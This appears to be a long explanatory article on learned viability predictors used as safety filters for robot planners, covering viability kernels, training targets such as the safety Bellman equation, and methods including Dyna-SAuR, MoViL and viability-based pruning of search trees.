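# Learned viability predictors as safety filters for model-based planners

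## What does it mean to filter a plan by predicted survival?

A learned viability predictor is a function fitted to past experience that estimates whether a machine can still avoid failure after it takes a proposed action. Engineers build such predictors into safety filters, which sit between the program that chooses actions and the machine that carries them out. The filter checks each proposed action and alters or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Most of the research concerns robots such as cars, drones and walking machines.

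A planner is a program that chooses actions. It takes a set of possible actions or action sequences, predicts the result of each, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a goal. To make these predictions, it needs a model of how the world responds. An engineer can write this model from physics, or a program can learn it from data, in which case it is called a world model.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) points out that a robot's mission usually lasts longer than its planning horizon. A plan can therefore look harmless at every step and still leave the robot in a state it cannot escape. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that break no rule now can lead to states from which nobody can prevent a catastrophe.

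### A car and a wall

A car is driving straight at a wall with no room to swerve, and it can brake at up to 6 m/s². It needs v²/(2·6) metres to stop from speed v. At 12 m/s, about 43 km/h, that is 144/12 = 12 metres.

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall at that speed. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall about 1.2 seconds later, still moving at roughly 18 km/h. A program that checks only for collisions would detect no problem yet, because the car hasn't touched anything.

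The state of the car is its distance from the wall and its speed, v. The failure set contains every state that counts as failure, here those in which the front of the car has passed the face of the wall. A state is viable if some course of action from it avoids the failure set forever. A state is doomed if it is not yet a failure but every course of action eventually leads to one. The car's state is viable when its distance to the wall is at least v²/12, so at 12 m/s it is viable at 20 metres and doomed at 10. The set of all viable states is called the viability kernel.

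Speed matters a great deal because stopping distance grows with its square. At 1 m/s, a collision becomes unavoidable 8 centimetres from the wall, so a plain collision check would do nearly as well as a viability check. At 24 m/s, it becomes unavoidable 48 metres away. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) makes the same point with a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h. As speed increases, the region from which the vehicle must hit the obstacle grows, while the obstacle stays the same size.

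### Viability theory and inevitable collisions

The mathematics is older than its use in robot filters. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, date the subject to 1976, when it began as an attempt to put the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into symbols. "Chance" became the idea that a system may have several ways to move on from where it is. "Necessity" became a set K of permitted states that the system must never leave. If G(x) stands for the velocities open to the system in state x, the two requirements are

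x′(t) ∈ G(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0.

Aubin and colleagues illustrate viability with two starting points inside the constraint set K. Every path from the first point leaves K in finite time, so it is not viable. The second point is viable because one path from it stays in K forever, even though another leaves. Viability therefore depends on which paths are possible, not on which one the system will take. A car 20 metres from a wall is viable if braking could still stop it in time, even if the driver is asleep.

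Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write the kernel as

Viab(K) = {x ∈ K | ∃u, ∀t ≥ 0, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K},

where u is a whole schedule of control inputs and φ(t, x, u) is the state that the system reaches at time t if it starts at x and follows that schedule. In words: the kernel contains each permitted starting state for which some schedule keeps the system permitted at every later time. K is simply everything outside the failure set.

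Roboticists arrived at much the same notion from the other side. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, given the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the definition to flight paths:

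X_ICS = {x | ∀η ∈ Γ(x, ∞), ∃s ≥ 0 such that η(s) ∈ X⁻}.

Γ(x, ∞) is the set of all paths of unlimited length that the aircraft can fly from x, and X⁻ is the set of forbidden states. A state x satisfies this formula if every path from it enters X⁻ at some point. This is the negation of the kernel's condition, that some schedule keeps the aircraft out of X⁻ at all times. Every possible state therefore belongs to exactly one of the two sets, and states already in collision belong to the inevitable collision set.

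The doomed region need not resemble the obstacles. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no manoeuvre can prevent a crash once the aeroplane is inside, every state in the cave is doomed, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid entering.

A nonviable state also cannot lead to a viable one. If it could, it would have a surviving path and would itself be viable, as Kalisiak and van de Panne (2007) argue in *Faster Motion Planning Using Learned Local Viability Models*, which treats the mathematicians' and the roboticists' definitions of viability as one idea. A planner that searches onward from a nonviable state towards a viable goal therefore wastes computation.

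Papers define "safe" differently, although the disagreement is only about the word. Hsu and colleagues call a state safe only if the robot can keep avoiding failure from it, so by their definition a drone flying too fast at a nearby obstacle is already unsafe. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call every state outside the failure set safe, and so conclude that some safe states inevitably lead to failure.

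### The parts of a safety filter

Hsu and colleagues reviewed a wide range of safety filters and found the same three parts in all of them. A monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe, and a decision rule determines what happens to that action. The third part is a backup policy, a controller designed only to avoid failure, which can take over. A learned viability predictor serves as the monitor.

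In one example, the car is 13 metres from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. The planner, which favours early arrival, proposes holding that speed for another 0.2 seconds. The monitor predicts that the car would travel 2.4 metres and end up 10.6 metres from the wall. It needs 12 metres to stop, so the new state is doomed. The decision rule rejects the proposal, and the backup policy brakes at once, stopping the car a metre short of the wall. If the car had been 20 metres away, the same proposal would have left it 17.6 metres from the wall, and the filter would have accepted the proposal.

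Some monitors look up a value computed or learned in advance for each state or action, while others simulate forward when the planner proposes an action. Model predictive shielding, one of the simpler schemes in the review, simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. It accepts the action only if the backup then brings the machine, without a failure on the way, to a state where it can remain safely, such as standing still. Filters also differ in how they intervene. Some switch from the planner's action to the backup's, and others search for the action closest to the proposal that still keeps the machine safe.

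The guarantee follows by induction. If the backup policy can save the machine now, and the filter accepts only actions after which the backup could still save it, then the backup can save it at every later step. This requires an accurate model and a correct monitor. Hsu and colleagues show that, given both and the exact kernel, there is an ideal filter that overrides an action exactly when it would take the machine out of the kernel. The planner can then be designed purely for the task, and separately from the filter, which handles safety.

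Real filters are more restrictive than that, often because of their backup policy. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) keeps a group of robots in what it calls "brake safe" states, from which all of them can brake as hard as possible without a collision. This is stricter than requiring that some control avoids a collision. If the car at 10 metres has an empty lane to its left, it may well be viable because it can swerve, but it is still not brake safe, and a filter whose only backup is braking will treat its state as unsafe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three current designs (backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper) by the set of states in which each one leaves the planner's action unchanged.

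The viability kernel matters because a system can be safe without being useful, as a parked car is. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. An engineer wants the largest set of states in which the machine can safely be left to do its work, and the viability kernel is by definition that set.

### Three quantities with one name

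Papers use "viability" for at least three different quantities. Aubin's definition is binary. A state is viable if at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) avoids failure from that state. A second definition is the probability that a particular policy avoids failure. A third is the probability of avoiding failure for a fixed number of steps, regardless of what happens afterward.

These can differ sharply, even for the car. Suppose it travels at 12 m/s and the driver brakes fully after a reaction delay that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one second. From 15 metres away, the car has 3 metres to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second, so the driver stops in time in a quarter of cases. If the driver instead brakes fully at once, and we consider only the next ten steps of a tenth of a second each, the car covers 9 metres in that second.

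| Question, for a car at 12 m/s | Wall 15 m away | Wall 10 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Can any policy avoid the wall for good? | Yes | No |
| How probably does the slow driver avoid it for good? | 25% | 0% |
| How probably does immediate full braking avoid it for ten steps? | 100% | 100% |

A predictor of the slow driver's chances would predict a crash at 15 metres, even though better driving would prevent it, so a poor reference policy makes a filter more likely to refuse safe actions. A predictor with a one-second horizon would predict survival at 10 metres, when a crash is already unavoidable, so a short horizon makes the filter more likely to accept fatal actions. Extending the horizon to two seconds fixes the second problem here, because within two seconds of full braking the car either stops or hits the wall.

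*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies humanoid robots that perform flips. It defines viability as V = Pr(Δ > H), where Δ is the number of control steps until the robot fails under a given policy and H is the number of steps the prediction looks ahead. One policy continues the flip, and another aborts it and tries to land on its feet. Each policy has its own predictor because a robot in mid-air may be able to recover under one but not the other. In simulation, with disturbances at four times the baseline scale, the flip policy completed the motion in 15% of trials, while the abort policy ended upright in 62%. These are different measures of success, but the gap suggests how much viability can depend on which policy runs next.

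Eisele and colleagues use a definition closer to Aubin's. Their kernel contains a state if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set for T steps from that state with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk. They limit the horizon because they assume unbounded random disturbances, under which no policy can guarantee safety forever.

In many settings, a planner has little choice but to give up a yes-or-no safety verdict. In a crowd, almost any state could end in a collision if people moved in the worst possible way. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that the set of possible inevitable collision states there is often so large that the robot has to stop and wait far too much, so they estimated the probability of collision instead. Hsu and colleagues point out that a guarantee that tolerates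 a small failure probability δ permits failures even when every modelling assumption holds. They consider this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car, where the rare events that a statistical assessment tends to miss may be fatal.

### Why anyone would learn the kernel

The car's kernel can be written as one line of algebra, but most machines have no such formula, so we have to compute the kernel numerically.

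The standard method begins with a margin function g(x), which is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. Distance to the wall will do, if it counts as negative beyond the wall's face. The goal is the safety value V(x), the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as it can. For the car, V is the distance minus v²/12, which gives 8 at 20 metres and −2 at 10 metres. Negative means doomed. To find V without a formula, the computer lays a grid over all possible states and works backwards in time. It starts with V = g at the final step and then repeats

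V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V_{k+1}(f(x, u)) },

where f(x, u) is the state that follows x under action u. Each state receives the smaller of two numbers: its own margin now, and the best value it can reach in one step. If there are disturbances such as wind, the computer also takes the worst case over those. After enough repetitions the values usually stop changing, and the states with V ≥ 0 are the kernel.

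The exact method uses a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points and six variables need a trillion. A drone has twelve variables, which describe its position, its orientation and how fast each changes, and no computer can store the 10²⁴ values they require. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the exact method at six continuous state variables. LaValle writes that sampling-based planners do not compute the region of inevitable collision because it is too complicated. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most available approximations are either overly conservative or unable to give proper guarantees, and its own algorithm achieves safety for unlimited time in only two special cases.

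So researchers fit a function to examples instead, by methods that range from classifying recorded states to reinforcement learning. Kalisiak and van de Panne did this as early as 2007 to speed up planning. They observed that a collision check gives a planner only a sense of touch, and replaced it with a learned viability check based on simulated distance sensors. Planning time fell from 21.0 to 5.6 seconds on one problem and from 305.7 to 34.3 seconds on another. They report good results even though their viability models were heavily imperfect. Mistakes in their setting only waste search time, but when the same kind of function guards a physical machine, they can cause crashes. Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter that relies on a neural network's safety estimate has no guarantee by default.

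### What counts as survival

A predictor estimates the chance of avoiding whatever its designers labelled as failure, so "doom" and "survival" need not refer to the machine's own existence. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, use "alive" only to mean that a system satisfies the constraints placed on it.

Ju and colleagues, for instance, label it a failure when any part of the humanoid other than its feet touches the ground. This counts a fall in which the robot shields its head and hands as a failure, even if it gets up undamaged, but not a landing on its feet that is hard enough to damage a knee badly. They rejected a stricter label, which would have counted a failure as soon as the robot strayed too far from the intended motion, because robots often stray and recover.

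The failure can also be harm to someone other than the system itself. *Human-AI Safety* describes a hypothetical conversation in which a chatbot's advice about heating something in a microwave could lead to the user getting hurt. Before the chatbot replies, a safety filter would predict that outcome and change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

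## How is a survival estimate learned from experience?

Engineers train a viability predictor on a record of what a machine did. Each entry contains a state, an action, the state that followed and usually the margin. Engineers turn this record into training targets, the numbers that a neural network should output for each entry. Researchers use four main kinds of target, and the choice determines what the predictor's score means.

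A sledge on a hill is an example simple enough to work through by hand. State 1 is the flat top, where the rider can stay or push off. States 2, 3 and 4 are positions on a slope too icy for braking, so the sledge always slides to the next state. State 5, a pond at the bottom, is the failure set, and the sledge never leaves it. State 1 is therefore viable, and states 2, 3 and 4 are doomed.

### Labels from recorded outcomes

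The simplest training target labels each recorded state 1 if the machine survived the rest of the run and 0 if it failed. A network trained on these labels learns to estimate the share of runs in which the machine survived from similar states.

As with the slow driver, that share depends on who was in control. If half of the recorded riders eventually pushed off, the classifier scores the top of the hill at 50%, even though any rider could have stayed there safely.

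Recordings are also finite, so they can't show whether a robot would have stayed safe indefinitely. Chen, Li and colleagues, whose experiments on humanoid robots are discussed below, assume that a robot in a safe state at the end of a run would have stayed safe. They acknowledge that this assumption can bias the labels.

A second target avoids the difficulty by asking only about the next H steps. Let P_H(s) be the probability of failure within H steps of state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure, and otherwise

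P_H(s) = E[P_{H−1}(s′)], with P_0(s) = 0,

where s′ is the next state and E denotes an average over what might happen. The sledge in state 2 reaches the pond in three steps, so P_2 is 0 and P_3 is 1. Ju and colleagues' viability score for their humanoid is 1 − P_H. This target gives a true probability, and each label needs only H further steps of recording, but it carries no information about step H + 1.

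### Adding up "alive" rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, suggests another target. The machine receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives and nothing after a failure. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

S = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

A machine that never fails gets the maximum score, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (Ioannidis, Reda et al., 2025) uses this target and gives 95% of the maximum as an example threshold for accepting a plan.

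A plan that is certain to fail after n safe steps scores (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which is a fraction 1 − γⁿ of the maximum, so a score of 95% of the maximum does not mean a 95% chance of surviving. With γ = 0.75, the maximum is 4 and the threshold is 3.8.

| Plan | Score | Share of maximum | Verdict at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure after 10 safe steps | 3.77 | 94.4% | Refused |
| Certain failure after 11 safe steps | 3.83 | 95.8% | Accepted |
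| 5% risk of immediate failure, then safe forever | 3.80 | 95.0% | Accepted |
| 1% risk of failure at every step | 3.84 | 96.1% | Accepted |

The filter accepts a plan that is certain to end in disaster if the disaster is eleven steps away. It also accepts the last plan in the table, which has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred steps.

Suppose a clock has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after each step. The score divided by its maximum is exactly the probability that the machine is still alive when the clock stops. With γ = 0.75, the clock runs for four steps on average, so the "long-run" score covers a very short period. A larger γ extends that period. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure passes the 95% threshold only if at least 299 safe steps come before it, which takes about six seconds for a robot that chooses fifty actions a second. But the score still mixes how late a failure comes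 with how likely it is.

Eisele and colleagues use a variant that also gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. With their γ of 0.99, scores run from −100 for immediate failure to +100 for none. They prove that a score Q implies a minimum for the expected number of steps until failure, T:

E[T] ≥ log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ))/2).

A score of 0 therefore implies an average of at least 69 steps before failure, but machines with very different risks of immediate failure can have the same score. A machine that always fails after 69 steps scores about 0, and so does one that fails immediately half the time and never fails otherwise.

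The "safety critics" in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan et al., 2020) and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2021) estimate much the same quantity. They are networks trained to predict a discounted probability of failure, E[γᵀ], where T is again the number of safe steps before failure. This probability equals 1 minus the ratio of the "alive" score to its maximum, so a 5% limit on it misses the same failures as the 95% threshold.

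### The safety Bellman equation

The fourth target is the safety value V, the lowest future margin under the safest possible control. Once the values in the grid calculation described earlier stop changing, they satisfy

V(s) = min{ g(s), max V(s′) },

where g is the margin and the maximum is over the states that the machine can reach next. This is the safety Bellman equation. An ordinary reinforcement learning score adds up rewards, so many good steps can make up for one bad one. Here nothing can make up for a bad step, because the minimum keeps the worst margin.

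In the sledge example, the margins are 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the way down and −1 in the pond. V starts equal to g, and each sweep applies the equation to every state using the values from the previous sweep.

| | State 1 (top) | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 (pond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin g | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After sweep 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After sweep 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
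| After sweep 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first sweep, state 4 gets min{1, −1} = −1, because it leads only to the pond. State 3 still gets min{2, 1} = 1, because state 4 had a value of 1 when the sweep began. The value −1 reaches state 3 in the second sweep and state 2 in the third. The top keeps its value of 4 because the rider can stay there. A fourth sweep changes nothing, and the signs are correct for all five states.

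A filter has to score actions as well as states. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore learn a value for each pair of state and action. This value is the worst margin that follows if the robot takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Finding the safest next action would mean searching every possible movement of a humanoid with 29 joints, so they train a second network to propose it. The filter can then score an action without a model of the robot's physics.

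### Why researchers discount the safety value

A network can satisfy this equation with the wrong values. Suppose it starts with V = −1 everywhere. The top of the hill gets min{4, max{−1, −1}} = −1, and every other state also gets −1. The equation already holds, so training stops, and the network rates the safe hilltop as certain to fail. The grid method avoids this by starting from V = g, but a neural network starts from arbitrary weights.

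Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, connected the safety value to reinforcement learning, and their discounted form of the equation is now the usual starting point:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }.

The discount makes the update a contraction, so each sweep multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to the same answer from any starting estimates. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the discount because the update lacks this property without it. For the sledge with γ = 0.75, a hilltop value of −1 becomes 0.25·4 + 0.75·(−1) = 0.25 after one sweep and converges to 4 with further sweeps.

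The price is that the answer changes:

| Discount | State 1 (top) | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 (pond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.75 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.50 | −1 |
| γ = 0.9 | 4 | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.80 | −1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 4 | −0.91 | −0.95 | −0.98 | −1 |

With γ = 0.75, states 2 and 3 have positive values although nothing can keep the sledge out of the pond. A filter that accepts every positive value would let the rider push off. Discounting alone can cause false acceptances but not false refusals, because the formula mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the true safety value.

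Raising γ towards 1 restores the correct values but slows training. At γ = 0.99, the contraction guarantees only that 69 sweeps will halve an initial error. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a discount below 1 is therefore one more reason why a learned safety score carries no guarantee.

Other researchers have changed the formula. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an alternative that contracts more strongly and can therefore converge faster. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that contracts while preserving the meaning of the value's sign. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the values from this update still shrink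 towards zero when the relevant failure is far away. A small fitting error can then flip the sign, even if it is right in theory.

### Recorded outcomes or bootstrapping?

One way to get a training target for the safety value is to wait until the run ends and take the lowest margin the machine reached. The other, called bootstrapping, uses the network's current estimate for the next state. Bootstrapping works with fragments of runs and can start before a run is over. But early in training the estimates are mostly wrong, and a warning travels back only one step per update, as in the hill example.

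Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a Unitree G1 humanoid in *λ-Reachability*. They trained a walking policy, then learned safety values for it on flat ground, on rough ground and with moving obstacles. A random event at the start of each simulated run pushed the robot towards failure. They also tested an intermediate method, which looks ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average, and takes the worst margin over that stretch. It sometimes includes the network's estimate at the end of the stretch, but less often when the stretch is longer.

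Their main error measure is the share of states rated safe among those from which the robot later failed:

| Training target | Flat ground | Rough ground | Moving obstacles | Real robot, pushed | Real robot, balls thrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step bootstrapping | 49% | 60% | 60% | 45% | 72% |
| Random look-ahead | 0.2% | 6% | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Recorded outcomes | 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 20% | 23% |

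One-step bootstrapping missed about half of the upcoming failures even in the easiest simulation. It did much worse than the method trained on recorded outcomes, but the test favored that method because Chen and colleagues scored every method against the same kind of label it was trained on. They also trained their own method for only 2,000 steps, and a one-step learner might close some of the gap with longer training.

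Longer look-ahead did not always help on the real robot. When people pushed it, an average look-ahead of two steps missed 19% of coming failures and did slightly better than a look-ahead of 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensor readings made the distant future too hard to predict. The longer look-ahead did clearly better with the thrown balls, which flew along smooth paths that a motion-capture system tracked.

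That experiment evaluated only one fixed policy, so it didn't test the best argument for bootstrapping, which is that a bootstrapped target with a maximum over actions can combine pieces of different runs. Recorded outcomes show only what happened to the people or programs in control. If one rider reached the hilltop and pushed off, and another stayed there, the bootstrapped estimate can reflect that the first rider could have stayed too.

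That maximum introduces a risk, because the network may overrate an untried action and the maximum will then select it. In their humanoid experiments, Zhang and colleagues penalise the proposing network for proposing actions that differ from those in the data. They also let it control the robot on some training runs, so that training includes the actual outcomes of its choices.

### Why the data must contain failures

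If no recorded run fails, every label is "survived", every "alive" score is at its maximum, and every margin is positive. A network that calls every state safe fits such data perfectly. A few failures may not help much, because if one state in a thousand is doomed, the same network is still right 99.9% of the time while missing every doomed state.

Failures also tend to disappear from the data as the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a large store of old experience, including failures and near misses, so that the network can still recognize them.

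On a physical robot, each of these examples can mean a broken machine or an injured person. Most researchers therefore collect failures in simulation, but estimates learned there can be less reliable on the real robot. When Chen and colleagues applied safety values trained in simulation to recordings from the real robot, the share of coming failures that the random look-ahead method missed on flat ground rose from 0.2% to 20%. The recorded-outcome method got worse by about as much, so the choice of target doesn't explain the decline.

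### Dyna-SAuR: failing inside a learned model

In Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, most failures occur inside a model that the program learns. The method starts with recorded data and then repeats four steps.

1. Train seven networks to predict the next state. Where they disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. Train a safety filter entirely inside this model with the "alive" reward and failure penalty described above. Entering an uncertain region counts as a failure too.
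3. Train the task policy with the filter switched on, partly in the model and partly in the actual environment, and record what happens there.
4. Add the new data and start again. The model is now reliable over a larger region, so the next filter can permit more.

Treating uncertainty as failure neatly solves the problem of untried actions. A run ends with a penalty when it enters a region where the seven networks disagree, so the filter cannot exploit a mistaken prediction there.

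Failures inside the model waste only computing time, so the program can practise them deliberately. It starts 30% to 45% of its practice runs from states shortly before an earlier failure, where a correction may still be possible. When Eisele and colleagues switched off this choice of starting states in their first test task, failures increased.

The method was tested on two simulated machines, with ten runs each. One is a cart that must balance a pole while moving quickly to a goal near the end of its track. The other is a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, which fails if its body rises too high, sinks too low or tilts too far. Once the walker jumps too hard, no movement in the air can keep it below the height limit, so the filter has to act before take-off.

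Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than any of the three methods it was compared with. On the cart task, it failed at most once per run. It had the highest return of the safe methods on the cart and matched the best of them on the walker. A similar method without any safety mechanism had higher returns on both tasks.

But the failure count leaves out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. They collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, and the walker's total equals a hundred rounds of the later data collection. The comparison is fair because they gave the safety-trained competitors the same number of practice steps before counting failures, but "fewer failures during training" covers only the failures after those steps. The approach makes most sense where such data already exists, for instance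 in logs from an older controller, which Eisele and colleagues say would work equally well.

The walker's returns also stopped improving after a strong start. Eisele and colleagues take this as a sign that the method has difficulty expanding the reliable region when there are many variables.

### Monotone viability learning: no new data at all

Wang and Zhang go further and collect nothing new. Their method, MoViL, learns from a fixed set of recordings, and it replaces the safety value with a series of yes-or-no questions. It starts with K₀, the set of all states that are not failures, and then shrinks it:

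K_{k+1} = the states in K_k from which some action is certain to lead back into K_k.

For the sledge, K₀ contains states 1 to 4. K₁ loses state 4, K₂ loses state 3, and K₃ contains only the hilltop. These are the states with positive values after each sweep in the earlier table. The sets can only shrink, and Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, they converge to the viability kernel. No discount is necessary, and the labels are always 0 or 1, however far away the failure is.

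A fixed record is not enough to check whether some action would lead from a state into the previous set, so the method estimates the share of recorded actions that did. It keeps the state if this estimate is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set at 0.1.

This method can fail when the recorded people acted badly. Suppose 95% of the riders recorded at the hilltop pushed off immediately. The method keeps the hilltop for the first three rounds because it has not yet discarded the whole slope. In the fourth round, only the 5% who stayed count as safe, so the method discards the hilltop, the only viable state on the hill. It never restores a discarded state, and it may next discard any state that relied on the hilltop.

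Wang and Zhang protect against this with "witnesses". If the record contains k safe steps in a row from some state, that state stays in the set for round k, whatever the network predicts. A single rider who stayed at the top long enough would therefore keep that state in the set. This is sound when the same action always has the same result. If results are partly random, one safe run proves much less, and their theorem on learning from recordings assumes no randomness.

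The theorem also shows what p_min has to achieve. Let ε₊ be the most by which the network overestimates a share and ε₋ the most by which it underestimates one. Let α be the smallest share of safe recorded actions in the viable states that the method should keep. The learned set then keeps those states and admits no doomed ones if

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋.

If p_min is too low, the network's errors cause the filter to accept some doomed states. If it is too high, the filter rejects viable states where few people in the recordings chose the safe action.

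The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so Wang and Zhang could compute the true kernel on a grid and compare the learned one with it. They also tested FISOR, an earlier offline method with discounted values, and FVI, which uses the sign-preserving update mentioned above.

| Method | Doomed states accepted | Viable states refused | Training time |
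|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

FISOR rejected far more viable states. Wang and Zhang explain that its zero threshold does not mark the exact boundary of the kernel. If FISOR discounts as Fisac and colleagues do, the discount alone would have caused the opposite error, so another part of the method is probably responsible.

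MoViL and FVI were about equally accurate, but FVI took 65 times as long and was given the car's equations of motion, which MoViL did not have. MoViL's yes-or-no labels should give it an advantage in predicting distant failures, but the test provides little evidence on this because MoViL's accuracy levelled off after about ten rounds, which is one second of driving.

Wang and Zhang then ran MoViL three times on each of 17 standard simulated tasks with running robots and self-driving cars. A policy that imitates good recorded runs proposes an action, and a network trained on the final set decides whether to accept it. If the network rejects it, the program picks whichever of ten candidate actions is predicted to cause the fewest safety violations. The violation counts are scaled so that 1 is the permitted limit. MoViL still committed some violations, but it averaged 0.04 on the robot tasks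 and 0.03 on the driving tasks, the lowest of seven methods, and stayed within the limit on all 17. GSCO was the only other method to stay within the limit on every task, but its average returns were lower.

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes, suggests that the viability check matters. On the eight robot tasks, the imitating policy alone earned the highest return, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost reduced violations but lost a lot of return. The full method had fewer violations than either, so choosing when to intervene worked better than always intervening. Removing the witnesses raised the cost and lowered the return.

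The effect of p_min varied by task. For a drone flying in circles, raising it from 0.005 to 0.2 substantially reduced the safety cost but also lowered the return. At 0.3, the cost rose again and the return kept falling. For a car driving in circles, values above 0.1 reduced the return and barely improved safety, and in one of the driving tasks the setting had little effect. Wang and Zhang chose 0.1 as a reasonable balance. All three tasks are among the 17 in their main results, so it is unclear how well that value would work on a machine they had not tuned it for.

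## How does the filter veto or choose among a planner's proposals?

How the filter should use a viability predictor's scores depends on what the planner produces. Some planners build a large tree of possible movements before the machine moves, and the filter can cut off branches. Others generate many complete plans, which the filter can rank. If the planner produces only one action at a time, the filter has to accept it or replace it.

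### Pruning a search tree

A rapidly exploring random tree is a planner that searches by simulation. The tree begins as a single node, the machine's starting state. The planner picks a random target point, finds the node nearest to it, simulates one or more control actions from that node, and adds the resulting states as new nodes unless they collide with an obstacle. It repeats these steps until a branch reaches the goal.

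A collision check removes a branch only when the branch hits something. If a branch enters a dead end too fast to stop or turn, the planner may keep extending it in every direction until each offshoot crashes. Kalisiak and van de Panne therefore replaced the collision check with a nonviability check, which rejects a state if it is in collision or if a learned classifier labels it nonviable. They kept the collision test because the classifier occasionally accepts a state inside an obstacle. They left the rest of the planner unchanged.

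The classifier uses measurements of the vehicle's immediate surroundings and motion rather than a map, so a classifier trained in one environment can work in another. For a simulated bicycle, its inputs are the distances to the nearest obstacles ahead and 30° to either side, the bicycle's lean angle, and how fast that angle is changing. For a car, one sensor points straight ahead and two follow the curved paths that the car would take with the steering turned fully left or right. Kalisiak (2008), in *Toward More Efficient Motion Planning with Differential Constraints*, trained each classifier on a random drive of 100,000 simulated seconds, about 28 hours. He counted a state as viable if at least ten more seconds of collision-free driving followed it.

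If the classifier is exact and the goal is viable, pruning loses no solutions. A nonviable state can't lead to a viable one, so no path to the goal passes through the states the filter removes.

The argument fails if the goal is nonviable. Suppose someone planning a crash test asks for a path that brings a car to within a metre of a wall at 12 m/s. The car can reach that state but can't then avoid hitting the wall, and the same is true of the states just before it, so the filter would remove the last part of every solution. Kalisiak and van de Panne avoid this by growing a second tree backwards in time from the goal. The planner then only has to connect the two trees, which it can do at a viable state further back.

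The backward tree has its own classifier, with the sensors facing the other way, which rejects states that the machine could not have reached. Kalisiak's example is an aeroplane flying with a building immediately behind it. The aeroplane may have a safe future, but it would have had to fly through the building to get there.

Kalisiak and van de Panne reported these average planning times for the bicycle, with one classifier trained only in the first environment:

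| Environment | Without filter | With filter | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding corridors (training environment) | 21.0 s | 5.6 s | 3.8 times |
| Corridors with more turns | 13.5 s | 3.6 s | 3.8 times |
| Rooms with narrow doorways and small obstacles | 305.7 s | 34.3 s | 8.9 times |

The classifier clearly helped in environments it was not trained in, but the size of the gain in the rooms is uncertain. In Kalisiak and van de Panne's printed paper, the bicycle's planning time in the rooms falls from 105.7 to 40.8 seconds, only a 2.6-fold speed-up.

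Each viability check also takes longer than a collision check, because the program has to compute the sensor readings and run the classifier. In the training environment, the median number of checks fell by a factor of 5.2, but the median planning time fell by a factor of only 3.3.

The largest speed-up in Kalisiak's thesis was for the car in the training environment, where the average time fell from 574.8 to 6.1 seconds. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the unfiltered planner happened to handle that car badly. An older planner without a viability check took 75.2 seconds, so a speed-up of about 12 times is a fairer estimate than 94.

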